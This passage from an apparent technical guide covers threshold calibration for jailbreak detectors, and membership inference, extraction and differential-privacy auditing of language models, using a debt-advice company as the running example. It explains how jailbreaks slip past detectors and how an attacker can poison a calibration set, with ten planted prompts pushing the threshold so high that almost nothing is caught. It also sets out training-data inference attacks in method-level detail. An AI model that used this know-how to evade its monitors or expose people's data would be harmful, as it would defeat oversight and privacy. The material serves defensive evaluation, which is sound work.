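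The random choice of reference examples can also have a large effect. When the researchers redrew the bank at random for Mistral and kept the same test prompts, SAA detection ranged from 0% to 100%. They also ran MTK with 50 random seeds for each model. The published seed ranked first in average AUROC for three models and second for the fourth, so a typical seed would do worse. The researchers don't infer why MTK's developers chose those seeds.

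These detection rates are the share of attack prompts that were flagged, and many of the missed prompts may have done no harm. The researchers read 40 responses that an automated grader had labelled harmful and found that only three contained help someone could act on. With so few responses, the true share could be from about 2% to 20%. The attackers also used published jailbreaks without adapting them to the detector, and the models were small. The false-positive results don't depend on the attackers, so they are the stronger reason for other developers to check their own thresholds on real traffic.

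### Keeping the calibration set up to date

Real traffic is a better source of calibration prompts than a curated collection, but Bista and colleagues warn that confirmed-harmless examples are rarely a random sample. For instance, if staff only check requests that the detector has already flagged, the harmless ones they find will have unusually high scores. A threshold based on those scores would be too high, and the detector would miss attacks.

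The set should also include harmless requests on sensitive topics. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that its main detectors blocked most harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones, even though they rarely blocked harmless requests on another benchmark. Input length can also matter, since Kramár and colleagues found that detectors trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

Even a representative set goes out of date when the underlying model changes. Besides the updates that multiplied false alarms, Shire and Kim found one that cut the false-positive rate to about a twentieth of its earlier level but also lowered detection from 73.8% to 36.5%. A company that tracked only complaints from blocked users would have thought this update was an improvement.

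The company can find such problems by storing its harmless calibration prompts and rescoring them after each update. In one set of Shire and Kim's tests, a check based on rescored prompts caught 91.8% of the cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC caught 1.9%. Resetting the threshold on the rescored prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without any new labels.

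This repair gives an attacker a reason to tamper with the stored prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a budget of 1%, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so ten planted prompts with very high scores can push it so high that almost no prompt exceeds it. In Shire and Kim's experiment, poisoning 1% of the prompts this way left the detector catching at most 1.7% of harmful requests. The company should therefore restrict who can edit the set and test the detector on some labelled harmful prompts after every reset.

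New attacks can also arrive between updates. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes calibrating separately on each of several known prompt sources and raising an alarm when incoming traffic no longer matches any of them. A developer can learn from the alarm that traffic has changed, but still has to collect new data to measure how the threshold now performs.

### False-positive rates missing from published results

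Developers often can't tell from published work how many false alarms a detector would cause. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 evaluations of defences against retrieval poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents for an AI system to look up. Twelve gave no false-positive rate for the setting the defence would use in practice.

Kumar and Sahaym ran several of these filters themselves and found that the missing numbers mattered. One filter had no stated target and removed 24.4% of clean documents, and another removed 42.0%. A third had a target of 1% but removed 10.3%. A filter like that can miss very few attacks and still be useless, because it removes much of the material the system needs to answer questions.

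Their own filter also failed at its usual threshold. After a change to the planted documents, it missed 98.6% of them, although its AUROC was still 0.953. Resetting the threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate would have reduced the share missed to 32.1%.

### A checklist for reporting a threshold

A report on a threshold should give:

- The exact decision rule, including whether a score equal to the threshold counts as a flag, and the versions of the detector and the underlying model. The error rates should come from counting decisions under that rule. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) recalculated a reported false-positive rate of 50.0% and got 1.5%, or 23 of 1,500. The original software had estimated the rate by interpolating between other thresholds.
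- The source, date and number of the calibration prompts, and how staff confirmed that they were harmless.
- The false-positive budget and the result on separate, recent traffic, with counts. The debt-advice company might write "budget 1%; flagged 13 of 1,000 harmless requests from last week".
- A separate false-positive rate for each kind of harmless input, especially requests that resemble harmful ones. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, for example, report 0.0% on real data and 0.2% on synthetic data for a detector that protects AI agents.
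- The detection rate for each type of attack at that threshold, the number of attacks tested, and whether the attackers could adapt to the detector.
- The detection rates at slightly higher and lower thresholds, which would reveal a jump like the one for SAA.
- The expected number of correct and incorrect flags per day, and what happens to a flagged request.
- The events that require recalibration, and who may change the calibration set.

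## Testing whether a model reveals who was in its training data

The debt-advice company will keep its fine-tuned model only if a membership inference attack flags no more than 20 of 1,000 customers' training records at a false-positive rate of 1%. A weak attack could let a leaky model pass this test, and badly chosen non-members could make a safe model fail it.

### From one threshold to a comparison for each record

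The simplest attack uses the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a record. Training lowers the loss on the records the model is trained on, so the attacker guesses that every record with a loss below some threshold was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) credits this test to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017). That earlier paper also found that overfitting, where a model does better on its training data than on new data, is enough to make membership inference possible but isn't necessary for it. The company therefore can't rule out leakage just by checking that its model does equally well on training data and new data.

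Some records are easy to predict even for a model that never trained on them. If a customer wrote "none" in most boxes of the intake form, the loss will be low whether or not the form was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues measured how this affects the loss test on an image classifier, using 25,000 pictures it had trained on and 25,000 it hadn't. The test was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which it rates most likely to be training data.

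Their likelihood-ratio attack instead works out what score to expect for each record, with and without training on it:

1. Train many comparison models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them include the record and half don't.
2. Score the record on each comparison model as log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. On this scale the scores roughly follow a bell curve.
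3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on the record and another to the scores from models that didn't.
4. Score the record on the model under test, and divide the likelihood of that score under the first distribution by its likelihood under the second.

Suppose a record scores 4.0 on the model under test, which means that the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 98%. Comparison models that trained on the record have a mean score of 3.5, and the others have a mean of 1.0. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, so

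ratio = e^(−(4.0 − 3.5)²/2) / e^(−(4.0 − 1.0)²/2) = e^4.375 ≈ 79

The score is about 79 times as likely if the model trained on the record. An easy record that scores 5.0, where the two means are 5.2 and 5.0, has a ratio of about 0.98, which is no evidence of membership. The loss test would have flagged the easy record first because its score is higher.

The base rate matters here, as it does with a detector's scores. If only one in 100 of the attacker's candidates is a member, a record with a ratio of 79 is still slightly more likely to be a non-member.

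Carlini and colleagues used 256 comparison models in most of their tests. Each record is in half of the training samples, so the same models can be used to test every record. Their small image models took six minutes each to train, about 26 hours in total. The company's models would take longer. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned and tested each of their language models within an hour on one high-end processor, so 256 models like theirs would take at most 11 days.

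The attack takes less computation if the tester trains only models without the record and checks how unusual the observed score would be for a non-member. In the example, a non-member would score 4.0 or more about once in 740 times. Carlini and colleagues found this reduced version only slightly weaker, but *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) found a large gap. On the same collection of pictures, CIFAR-10, the full attack caught 10.3% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, and the reduced version caught 3.3%. A company with enough computing power for the full attack should probably use it.

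### Why average accuracy misleads

An attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members might identify ten of the members with certainty and flip a coin for everyone else. On average, it would get 10 + 995 = 1,005 of the 2,000 right, an accuracy of about 50.3%, and its AUROC would be about 0.505. Both figures are close to what random guessing would produce, even though the attack would expose ten people.

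Real attacks show the same pattern. One older method that Carlini and colleagues re-tested makes confident guesses only about unusual records. Its accuracy was 53.5%, worse than the loss test's 59.4%. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 2.2% of members, while the loss test found none and the likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

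The company's limit uses an FPR of 1%, which may not be low enough. At that rate, the imaginary attack would flag its ten certain members and about 1% of the other 990, or about 20 in total. The model could pass even though ten customers were completely exposed. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack would flag about 11 members, while pure guessing would flag one. The company should add a second limit at 0.1% before it starts testing. It would also need several thousand non-members, because 0.1% of 1,000 is a single record, and one unusual customer could determine the threshold.

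An attacker cares about how often a flag is right, which also depends on the share of candidates who are members, π:

share of flags that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

If one in ten of the people an attacker tests is in the training data, then 25% of the people flagged by an attack with a TPR of 3% and an FPR of 1% are actually in it. That is higher than the 10% base rate, but still weak evidence about any one person.

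Outsiders also have trouble setting the threshold, because they don't know who was in the training data. Jebreel and Sánchez had their simulated attacker set it using only comparison models. On image models trained with ordinary measures against overfitting, a threshold intended to give an FPR of 0.001% produced 0.033% on average. About 91% of flags were correct when 10% of candidates were members, and about 67% when 1% were. Audits whose testers know the membership list will therefore tend to overstate what an outsider could do with the same attack. This overstatement is a useful safety margin, because somebody may invent a better attack after the model is public.

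The same experiments suggest that the company can reduce leakage without making its model worse. Measures against overfitting, such as varying the training pictures, cut the attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 10.3% to 2.7%. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures cut it to 0.5%, although that step also changed the type of network. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 93.6% to 97.0%.

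### The most exposed records and planted ones

A TPR at a low FPR is still an average over all members, and some members are much more exposed than others. Unusual records tend to affect a model more than typical ones. If only one customer works at a lighthouse, the model may learn more from that customer's form than from the hundredth form from a nurse. The company could choose its 100 most unusual records in advance and report their TPR separately. If all ten exposed customers were in that group, the group's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% would be about 10%, compared with about 1% for all 1,000 members.

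Running the attack once and protecting only the customers it flags would be risky. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the attack with different random seeds and found that the set of records flagged at a very low false positive rate changed a lot from run to run. Rankings by likelihood ratio were more stable, though the very top still varied. To find out who is most at risk, the company should rank records over several runs.

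Testers can also plant made-up records, called canaries, in the training data. The company might write 1,000 fictitious intake forms and flip a coin for each to decide whether to include it, so that about 500 are added. After training, the testers measure how well an attack can tell the included forms from the excluded ones. They know which forms were included, and the coin flips ensure that the two groups don't differ systematically in any other way. The results can also establish a minimum for the privacy parameter ε, which the next section explains.

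The choice of canaries affects the result. Strings of random characters may be easier to memorise than any real form, while bland forms would understate the risk to people with unusual records, such as the lighthouse keeper. A sensible choice is to make some canaries about as unusual as the strangest real records. The company has to plan the canaries before training. Carlini and colleagues cite the cost of changing the training process as one reason most auditors only run a membership inference attack on the finished model.

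### Non-members that anyone could pick out

Suppose the company fine-tunes the model on last year's customer records and uses this spring's records as non-members, but it redesigned its intake form in January. An attack could then separate the two groups almost perfectly by recognising the new form, so its success would not be evidence that the model reveals who was in its training data.

Many tests of language models have had this flaw. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the problem and proposes a way to avoid it. A popular benchmark called WikiMIA treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a simple classifier that looks only at which words a text contains and never queries the language model. At an FPR of 5%, it identified 94.7% of members, far more than the best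 attack proposed on that benchmark.

Removing duplicates can cause a less obvious version of the problem. Another benchmark, MIMIR, takes members from the training part of a collection and non-members from the validation part, then drops non-members that overlap too much with the training data. Suppose a rare document appears twice in the collection. If both copies land in the training part, the developer deletes one, but if both land in the validation part, both stay because the benchmark compares validation texts only with training texts. The two groups therefore end up with different mixtures of documents. According to Wang and colleagues, other researchers found that a word-count classifier reached an AUROC of up to 0.86 on some parts of the benchmark.

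CheckMIABench uses models whose developers have published the training data, the order in which it was used, and copies of the model saved during training. Wang and colleagues took versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, saved at step 97,000, shortly before the end of the first pass through the data. They counted texts used before that step as members and texts used after it as non-members. Pythia's developers had shuffled the data before training, so the two groups should not differ systematically in date or style. To check this, Wang and colleagues trained several classifiers to separate the groups using only the texts. The best AUROCs were between 0.49 and 0.51, about what guessing would give.

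The debt-advice company has an easier job because it controls its own training data. Before fine-tuning, it can set aside a random sample of customers as non-members. It should keep near-identical forms, such as two from the same household, on the same side of the split. Otherwise the attack may flag a held-out customer whose partner's form was in the training data, and the testers would count that as a false alarm. As a final check, the company can train a word-count classifier to tell the two groups apart, which takes little compute. If the classifier does clearly better than chance on records it wasn't trained on, the company should fix the split before it runs any attack.

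### Current results on language models

On this cleaner split, six published attacks did no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues tried them on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and every AUROC was between 0.487 and 0.513. One attack found 2.5% of members at an FPR of 1% on the smallest model, but that was the best of 30 combinations of attack and model, and the attack did worse on larger models.

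None of the six attacks involves training reference models, so these results don't establish that pretrained models are safe. In work first released in 2025, Hayes and colleagues showed that stronger attacks can succeed against pretrained language models, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. These attacks require pretraining many reference models, which was too expensive for CheckMIABench. Testers who pretrain their own models can at least choose at random which documents to include, which gives them true non-members. Membership inference on a large pretrained model currently seems possible, but difficult and expensive.

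Fine-tuned models leak much more, because developers usually train them on less data and often repeat it several times. EZ-MIA, an attack by Ilić and colleagues, found 66.3% of members on GPT-2 at an FPR of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the previous best attack under the same conditions. The members and non-members in the test were separate sets of 10,000 passages from the training portion of one dataset, so the comparison avoids the date problem. A company that had audited the same model with the older attack would have missed most of the members that EZ-MIA found.

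EZ-MIA uses only the places where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next word or word fragment is wrong. At each one, it compares the log-probability of the correct word or fragment before and after fine-tuning. It then divides the sum of all increases by the sum of all decreases. If the changes in a short text are +0.9, +0.6 and −0.5, the score is 1.5/0.5 = 3. A high score suggests that the text was in the training data, because training raises the probability of the correct words in each training text, most strongly where the model gave them a low probability. The attack needs the original model and the probabilities from both models, but no other models for comparison.

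The next table compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

| Model | Training text | Fine-tuning | AUROC | Members found at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | News | Full | 0.993 | 82.6% |
| GPT-2 (124 million) | News | LoRA | 0.553 | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | News | Full | 0.998 | 98.6% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | News | LoRA | 0.835 | 7.7% |
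| Llama-2 (7 billion) | News | Full | 0.999 | 99.0% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | News | LoRA | 0.840 | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek distilled model (8 billion) | Emails | LoRA | 0.886 | 3.3% |

LoRA reduced leakage in every comparison, but it protected the larger models less. A developer who tested it only on the smallest model would conclude that it nearly eliminates leakage, but on Llama-2 the attack still found more than one in six members. The email model has a higher AUROC than Llama-2 with LoRA, but at an FPR of 1% the attack found far fewer of the email model's members.

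Leakage also depends on the amount of training data. In a separate LoRA test, the AUROC fell from 0.870 with 10,000 training passages to 0.724 with 250,000. The debt-advice company has only 10,000 customers, so it should expect leakage near the higher end of that range. Stopping training early may not reduce leakage enough. On GPT-2-XL with full fine-tuning, EZ-MIA found 54.1% of members after a single pass through the data.

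Visitors to the company's website see only text, so they can't run EZ-MIA. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) tests an attack that needs only the model's text output. The attack asks the model many times for the next word in a passage, uses the answers to estimate the probability of the actual next word, and repeats this throughout the passage. At a false positive rate of 5%, it found 67.3% of members on GPT-5-Chat, 36.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5, an average of 42.0%.

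But the members and non-members in this test differ by date. They come from WikiMIA-25, which Yi and Li built from Wikipedia events (*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, 2026). Events added in 2015 and 2016 count as members, and events from March to September 2025 count as non-members. A model could predict the text about an old event well because its training data covered the event elsewhere, even if the data never included that exact text. The models' developers also don't publish their training data, so the labels are assumptions.

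One step in the attack makes this worse by placing known members before the text in some queries and known non-members in others, then comparing the effect on the text's probability. In this benchmark, the known members describe old events and the known non-members describe recent ones, so the step may detect that a text resembles other old texts. In a test on Pythia with the original WikiMIA, which also splits by date, the step raised the attack's AUROC from 58.8% to 84.8%, so most of the attack's apparent power came from a step that could respond to dates as well as to memorisation.

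The sample was also small, with at most 120 non-members, so an FPR of 5% corresponds to about six texts. The 42.0% is therefore weak evidence that commercial models reveal their training data, and the differences between the three models don't reliably show which one leaks most. A more convincing test would need a developer's help. Niu and colleagues note that an authorised auditor could use planted documents, whose inclusion the developer can verify.

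The number of requests the attack needs and their cost are more directly useful for setting controls. Testing 240 short texts took about 240,000 requests per model, or roughly 1,000 per text, and cost between $78 and $267. If the debt-advice company allowed each account 100 requests a day, an attacker with one account would need about ten days to check a single short record this way.

### Membership and verbatim extraction

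Membership inference works only if the attacker already has the record, or a good guess at it. In an extraction attack, the attacker gets the model to output training text they didn't have. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of leakage and extraction as a stronger attack. For example, a neighbour could use membership inference to confirm that someone sought debt advice. With extraction, a stranger who knows nothing about that person could get the assistant to print their income and debts.

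Extraction can also depend on membership inference. An attacker may generate many texts and then use a membership test to pick out the real training records. If few of the texts are training records, false positives can easily outnumber them, so the test is useful to the attacker only at a very low false-positive rate.

The two risks need separate tests because a control can reduce one without reducing the other. If the company blocks any answer that contains an account number, strangers will find it harder to extract one. But the filter doesn't change what the model has memorised, so the neighbour could still test a guess about an ordinary part of the form.

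To test for extraction, the company could put an invented account number in each of the 500 canary forms it adds to the training data and count how many the assistant reproduces. If it reproduces none, the 95% upper limit on the extraction rate is about 0.6% for similar forms and the prompts the testers used. The assistant could still fail the membership test on the same 500 forms, because training on a form can make it noticeably better at predicting that form even if it never reproduces it.

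## Setting privacy protections from leakage results

If the debt-advice company's model fails the membership test, the company has to retrain it with more noise. The test result doesn't show how much more, but differential privacy converts a limit on what an attack may achieve into a noise setting.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Imagine two sets of training data that are identical except that one contains a particular customer's form and the other doesn't. Training involves random choices, so either set could produce many different models. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible models,

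P(model in S, with the form) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without the form) + δ

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. When ε and δ are small, the form hardly changes which model comes out.

δ allows for rare failures. A procedure that published each customer's form with probability δ, and otherwise revealed nothing, would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. With 10,000 customers and δ = 1/10,000, it would publish one form on average. Developers therefore set δ well below one divided by the number of records. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, give a usual range of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, and note that standard noisy training doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way.

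The standard training method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random batch of records, giving every record the same chance of selection.
2. For each record in the batch, compute the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust the model's weights to predict that record better.
3. Shrink any gradient that is longer than a fixed length c down to that length. This is called clipping.
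4. Add up the clipped gradients, add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ × c, and use the noisy total to update the model.

A form from the company's only lighthouse keeper might produce a gradient eight times as long as c, which clipping would shrink to length c. Adding or removing the form would then change the batch's total gradient by at most c, which the noise can hide. A program called an accountant calculates the overall ε from σ, the batch size and the number of steps.

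*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) gives a formula for the highest accuracy any membership attack can reach when half the candidates are members. If the company trains on its 10,000 records in batches of about 100 for 300 steps, the formula caps accuracy at about 56% with σ = 1 and about 85% with σ = 0.5. Halving the noise therefore raises the attacker's maximum gain over guessing from about 6 percentage points to about 35.

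### From a limit on attacks to a limit on ε

Let S be all the models on which an attack would flag the customer's form. The chance of getting such a model with the form in the data is the attack's TPR, and the chance without it is the FPR. The definition then becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Suppose the company decides that no attack may exceed a TPR of 1% at an FPR of 0.1%. If δ is 0, e^ε can be at most 10, so ε can be at most ln 10, or about 2.3. The company's original limit, a TPR of 3% at an FPR of 1%, is stricter because it requires an ε of at most ln 3, or about 1.1.

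*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* stresses that these probabilities are for one fixed record over many possible training runs. The cap therefore protects a customer with an unusual record, such as a lighthouse keeper, as much as one with a common record, such as one of a hundred nurses. An ordinary membership test averages over customers, so its result can't guarantee protection for each one.

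The cap soon becomes useless as ε grows. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so at an FPR of 0.1% the formula allows a TPR of nearly 300%. Applying the definition to the models on which the attack doesn't flag the form gives a second cap, but that cap is 99.97%. Yet 8 is within the range developers conventionally choose, which is 2 to 10 according to Kulynych and colleagues.

The company could also start by deciding how certain an attacker may become about one person. *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit 𝜖 in differentially private deep learning* (Bernau, Eibl and colleagues, 2021) recommends this approach because privacy law is often concerned with whether someone can identify an individual. With δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 2.3, an attacker who starts 50% sure that the neighbour is in the data can become at most 91% sure, and one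 who starts at 10% can reach at most about 53%. At ε = 1.1, the first attacker can reach at most 75%.

### Calibrating the noise directly

Choosing ε first and then translating it into attack rates usually adds more noise than the target requires, because each amount of noise satisfies many pairs of ε and δ, and a single pair captures only part of the protection. The next table shows the difference for the simplest case, a single calculation with bell-curve noise and δ = 10⁻⁵. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas behind the last column.

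| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, from ε alone | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, from ε alone | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, from all the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.0% | 0.30% | 0.26% |
| 2.3 | 10% | 1.0% | 0.58% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 7.7% |

A developer who wants a TPR of at most 1% at an FPR of 0.1% would use ε = 2.3, which in this case requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.76 times c. That much noise limits the TPR to 0.58%, so a standard deviation of 1.31 times c, about a quarter less, would be enough to meet the 1% target.

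Kulynych and colleagues developed a method that does this for DP-SGD over thousands of steps. The developer sets an FPR and the highest acceptable TPR. A program computes the best possible attack for a trial noise level, then raises or lowers the noise until it finds the smallest amount that meets the target. For a training run of 10,000 steps, the search takes about a minute on an ordinary computer. The method needed as little as half the noise of the standard one for the same attack risk. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the method raised accuracy by as much as 18.3 percentage points at the same risk. These are the largest gains, so the company should run the calculation for its own training plan before expecting similar ones.

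Setting a limit on the attack's advantage, which is its true positive rate (TPR) minus its false positive rate (FPR), cut the noise by a factor of up to 3.5. But advantage is an average-case measure like accuracy, so this calibration can weaken protection at low FPRs, where it matters most. With a maximum advantage of 50 percentage points, the TPR at an FPR of 10% could in the worst case be about 30 points higher than under standard calibration. The increase is smaller for Gaussian noise, but Kulynych and colleagues still recommend limiting the TPR at a low FPR instead.

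### Why a large ε often works anyway

Models trained with an ε of 7 or more often resist the best known attacks, although the guarantee is close to meaningless by the simple formula. Part of the reason, as the table shows, is that the noise behind ε = 8 can protect people better than that number alone would indicate. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason. Differential privacy covers an attacker who already knows every record except one, and every possible dataset, including the hardest to protect. The neighbour curious about one customer knows almost none of the other forms, and the company's data may be easier to protect than the worst case. The paper defines a weaker privacy measure for attackers with this kind of uncertainty, and finds that a large ε often corresponds to a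 much smaller value on that measure.

The company can't rely on the attacker being ignorant, though. A former employee might have last year's customer list, and the company can't recall a model once someone has copied it. In experiments, attackers who could choose the whole training set also came close to the theoretical worst case. Kulynych and colleagues rely on these experiments when they treat accountants' results as accurate.

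Setting ε = 1.1 would keep the company within its 3% limit against any attack, including ones not yet invented. At ε = 8, the company would be relying mostly on its membership test, and should treat the noise as a promising defence that has so far withstood particular attacks.

### Auditing the claimed ε

Even a small ε protects nobody if the training code doesn't match the proof. Dorseuil and colleagues mention noise of the wrong size and faulty random selection of records as errors that can break a guarantee. A privacy audit looks for such errors by running an attack and calculating the smallest ε that could explain its success. With δ = 0, rearranging the earlier bound gives

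ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR)

Suppose an attack flags 100 of 1,000 members and 1 of 1,000 non-members. The point estimate is ln(0.1/0.001), or about 4.6. But this depends heavily on a single false alarm. At 97.5% confidence, the true FPR could be as high as 0.56%, and the true TPR as low as 8.2%. Both limits hold together with at least 95% confidence, so the auditor can claim only that

ε ≥ ln(0.082 / 0.0056) ≈ 2.7

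If the company had claimed an ε of 2.3, this result would be strong evidence that the claim is false, and its engineers should look for a bug before adding noise. If it had claimed 4, the audit would have found no violation. The same rates in a larger sample of 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members would raise the lower bound to about 3.9.

A low result may only mean that the auditor used a weak attack. Ilić and colleagues found 14.0% of members with EZ-MIA and 1.8% with the previous best attack, on the same fine-tuned GPT-2 and at the same FPR of 0.1%. Putting those rates into the formula gives point estimates for ε of 4.9 and 2.9. The model was trained without privacy noise, so neither number is its true ε. An audit can therefore disprove a claim that ε is at most 2.3, but can't prove it.

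Audits can also produce false alarms. Many auditors try their attack at several thresholds and report the one that gives the highest ε, which favors lucky results. Dorseuil and colleagues simulated this practice on a mechanism whose true privacy level they knew. The bounds should have been too high at most 5% of the time, but they were too high in up to 19.4% of audits. A company that audited this way could easily reject a correct model and retrain it with unnecessary noise.

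Dorseuil and colleagues then re-ran experiments from five published papers that had used this practice, and calculated the bounds with valid methods. The new bounds were 5% to 93% lower. In the most extreme case, the bound for a model with a proven ε of 1 fell from 0.54 to 0.04. Part of the drop occurs because the valid methods are overcautious, so the old bounds are still useful as rough estimates. The easiest fix is to choose the threshold on one part of the data and calculate the bound on the rest. As a default, they suggest a more efficient version that splits the data into five parts, uses each part once to choose the threshold, and sets a stricter confidence level to compensate.

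### Auditing with one training run

The calculation of 2.7 assumes that the 2,000 results are independent. Results from a single model aren't, because every record's score depends on the same weights. The traditional solution is to train many models, half with a chosen record and half without. If each model took an hour, training the 2,000 models in the example would take the company 83 days on one processor.

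Steinke and colleagues showed how to get a valid lower bound on ε from one training run. The auditor makes up many records, flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data, and trains the model once. The auditor then uses an attack to guess which records were included, and may abstain on uncertain ones. If training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), regardless of the other guesses. More correct guesses than a given ε would plausibly allow are therefore evidence that the true ε is larger.

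Suppose the company plants 2,000 invented forms this way and decides in advance to make 101 guesses, naming the forms most likely to have been included. If 100 guesses are right, the true chance of a correct guess is at least 95.4% at 95% confidence. ε is therefore at least ln(0.954/0.046), or about 3.0. The company would get this result in about an hour instead of 83 days.

The number of planted records limits how high a lower bound on ε such an audit can establish. With 1,000 records, the bound would be only about 5.8 even if the model revealed everything and all 1,000 guesses were correct. Audits usually fall well short of this ceiling. In an experiment on an image model with a proven ε of at most 4, Steinke and colleagues could establish only that ε was at least 1.8, although they had access to the model's weights throughout training. The planted examples lowered the model's accuracy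 by less than 5%.

Newer methods get tighter bounds from a single run. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) used a stronger attack and raised the bound by up to three times in some cases. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tighter bounds from keeping each record's full score instead of reducing it to a guess of "in" or "out". *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports bounds close to the true value for various procedures. But according to Dorseuil and colleagues, one-run audits are still loose when the auditor sees only the finished model. A small ε from an outside auditor with only that access is therefore little reassurance to the company.

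### Protections without a guarantee

The company may prefer protections that damage the model less than noise does. It could remove duplicate forms, hide the model's probabilities from users, or filter the model's answers. These can all help, but none limits what an unknown attack could find.

Removing duplicates is worthwhile even with differential privacy. The guarantee normally covers one record, so if a customer's form appears twice, the limit for that customer is 2ε instead of ε. Removing the extra copy brings it back to ε. Removing duplicates doesn't help the lighthouse keeper, who has only one form, an unusual one.

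Duplicates also undermined SELENA, one of five defences for image models that *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* tested. SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then uses them to teach a final model. For each picture, it uses only the models that were not trained on that picture. This protects a picture that has no near-copy in the data. If there is a near-copy, the models used for it may have been trained on the original and can pass on what they learned. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack found 13.8% of mislabelled pictures, and 52.7% when the data could also contain a copy. SELENA's developers had thought such cases unlikely, but the researchers found some in CIFAR-10, the dataset they used for all their tests.

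Hiding a model's confidence scores can make a weak attack fail without removing the information that leaks. The HAMP defence randomises the scores but keeps the order of the model's answers. Against it, the standard attack found only 2.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, but an attack that used only whether the model's top answer was right found almost three times as many. The debt-advice assistant already hides its probabilities, but its text answers may still leak information.

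An output filter mainly reduces extraction. If it blocks exact copies of training records, it may make membership inference easier, because an attacker can take a blocked answer as a sign that the text was in the training data. The company should therefore run the membership test on the complete system, with the filter on, as well as on the model alone.

Earlier evaluations of the five defences were misleading partly because they averaged over all records. On an undefended model, an attack found 4% of members overall at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but it identified the most exposed picture 99.9% of the time. Measuring this directly took 20,000 models. The researchers closely approximated it with 64 by planting pictures designed to be as exposed as the worst real ones. With planted pictures and attacks adapted to each defence, they measured leakage from two to more than 50 times higher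 than the average over ordinary pictures. This also changed how the defences ranked. One that trains its final model only on synthetic pictures had looked like one of the most private, but the attack found 72.2% of its planted members, the second-worst result.

Earlier evaluations had also compared these defences with versions of DP-SGD that were much less accurate. The researchers instead tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and ignored its privacy guarantee. One version classified 91% of test pictures correctly but had an ε above 100 million, which guarantees no privacy. Every other defence with similar accuracy still leaked at least 5.5 times as much. Two defences were slightly more accurate, at 92% to 93%, but leaked far more. DP-SGD also stopped giving reasonable protection at around 92% accuracy.

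This evidence comes from small image models and a single dataset, so it may not apply to a fine-tuned language model. But if the company can't add enough noise for a useful guarantee, it should probably try clipping with a little noise before it relies on a special-purpose defence. It would then need to test the result with planted forms and the strongest attack available, because its ε would be too large to guarantee useful protection.

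### What regulators make of attack tests

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data. A developer's evidence can include tests of the model's resistance to membership inference, reconstruction and the repetition of training data, as well as information about how the developer chose the data and trained the model. The Board cautions that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

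*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226), from the US standards agency NIST, focuses on the mathematical guarantee and treats ε as only one part of the assessment. An evaluator also has to check whether the guarantee covers a whole person or a single record, and whether the software implements it correctly. A privacy audit can help check the software, because a lower bound on ε above the claimed value would reveal a fault.

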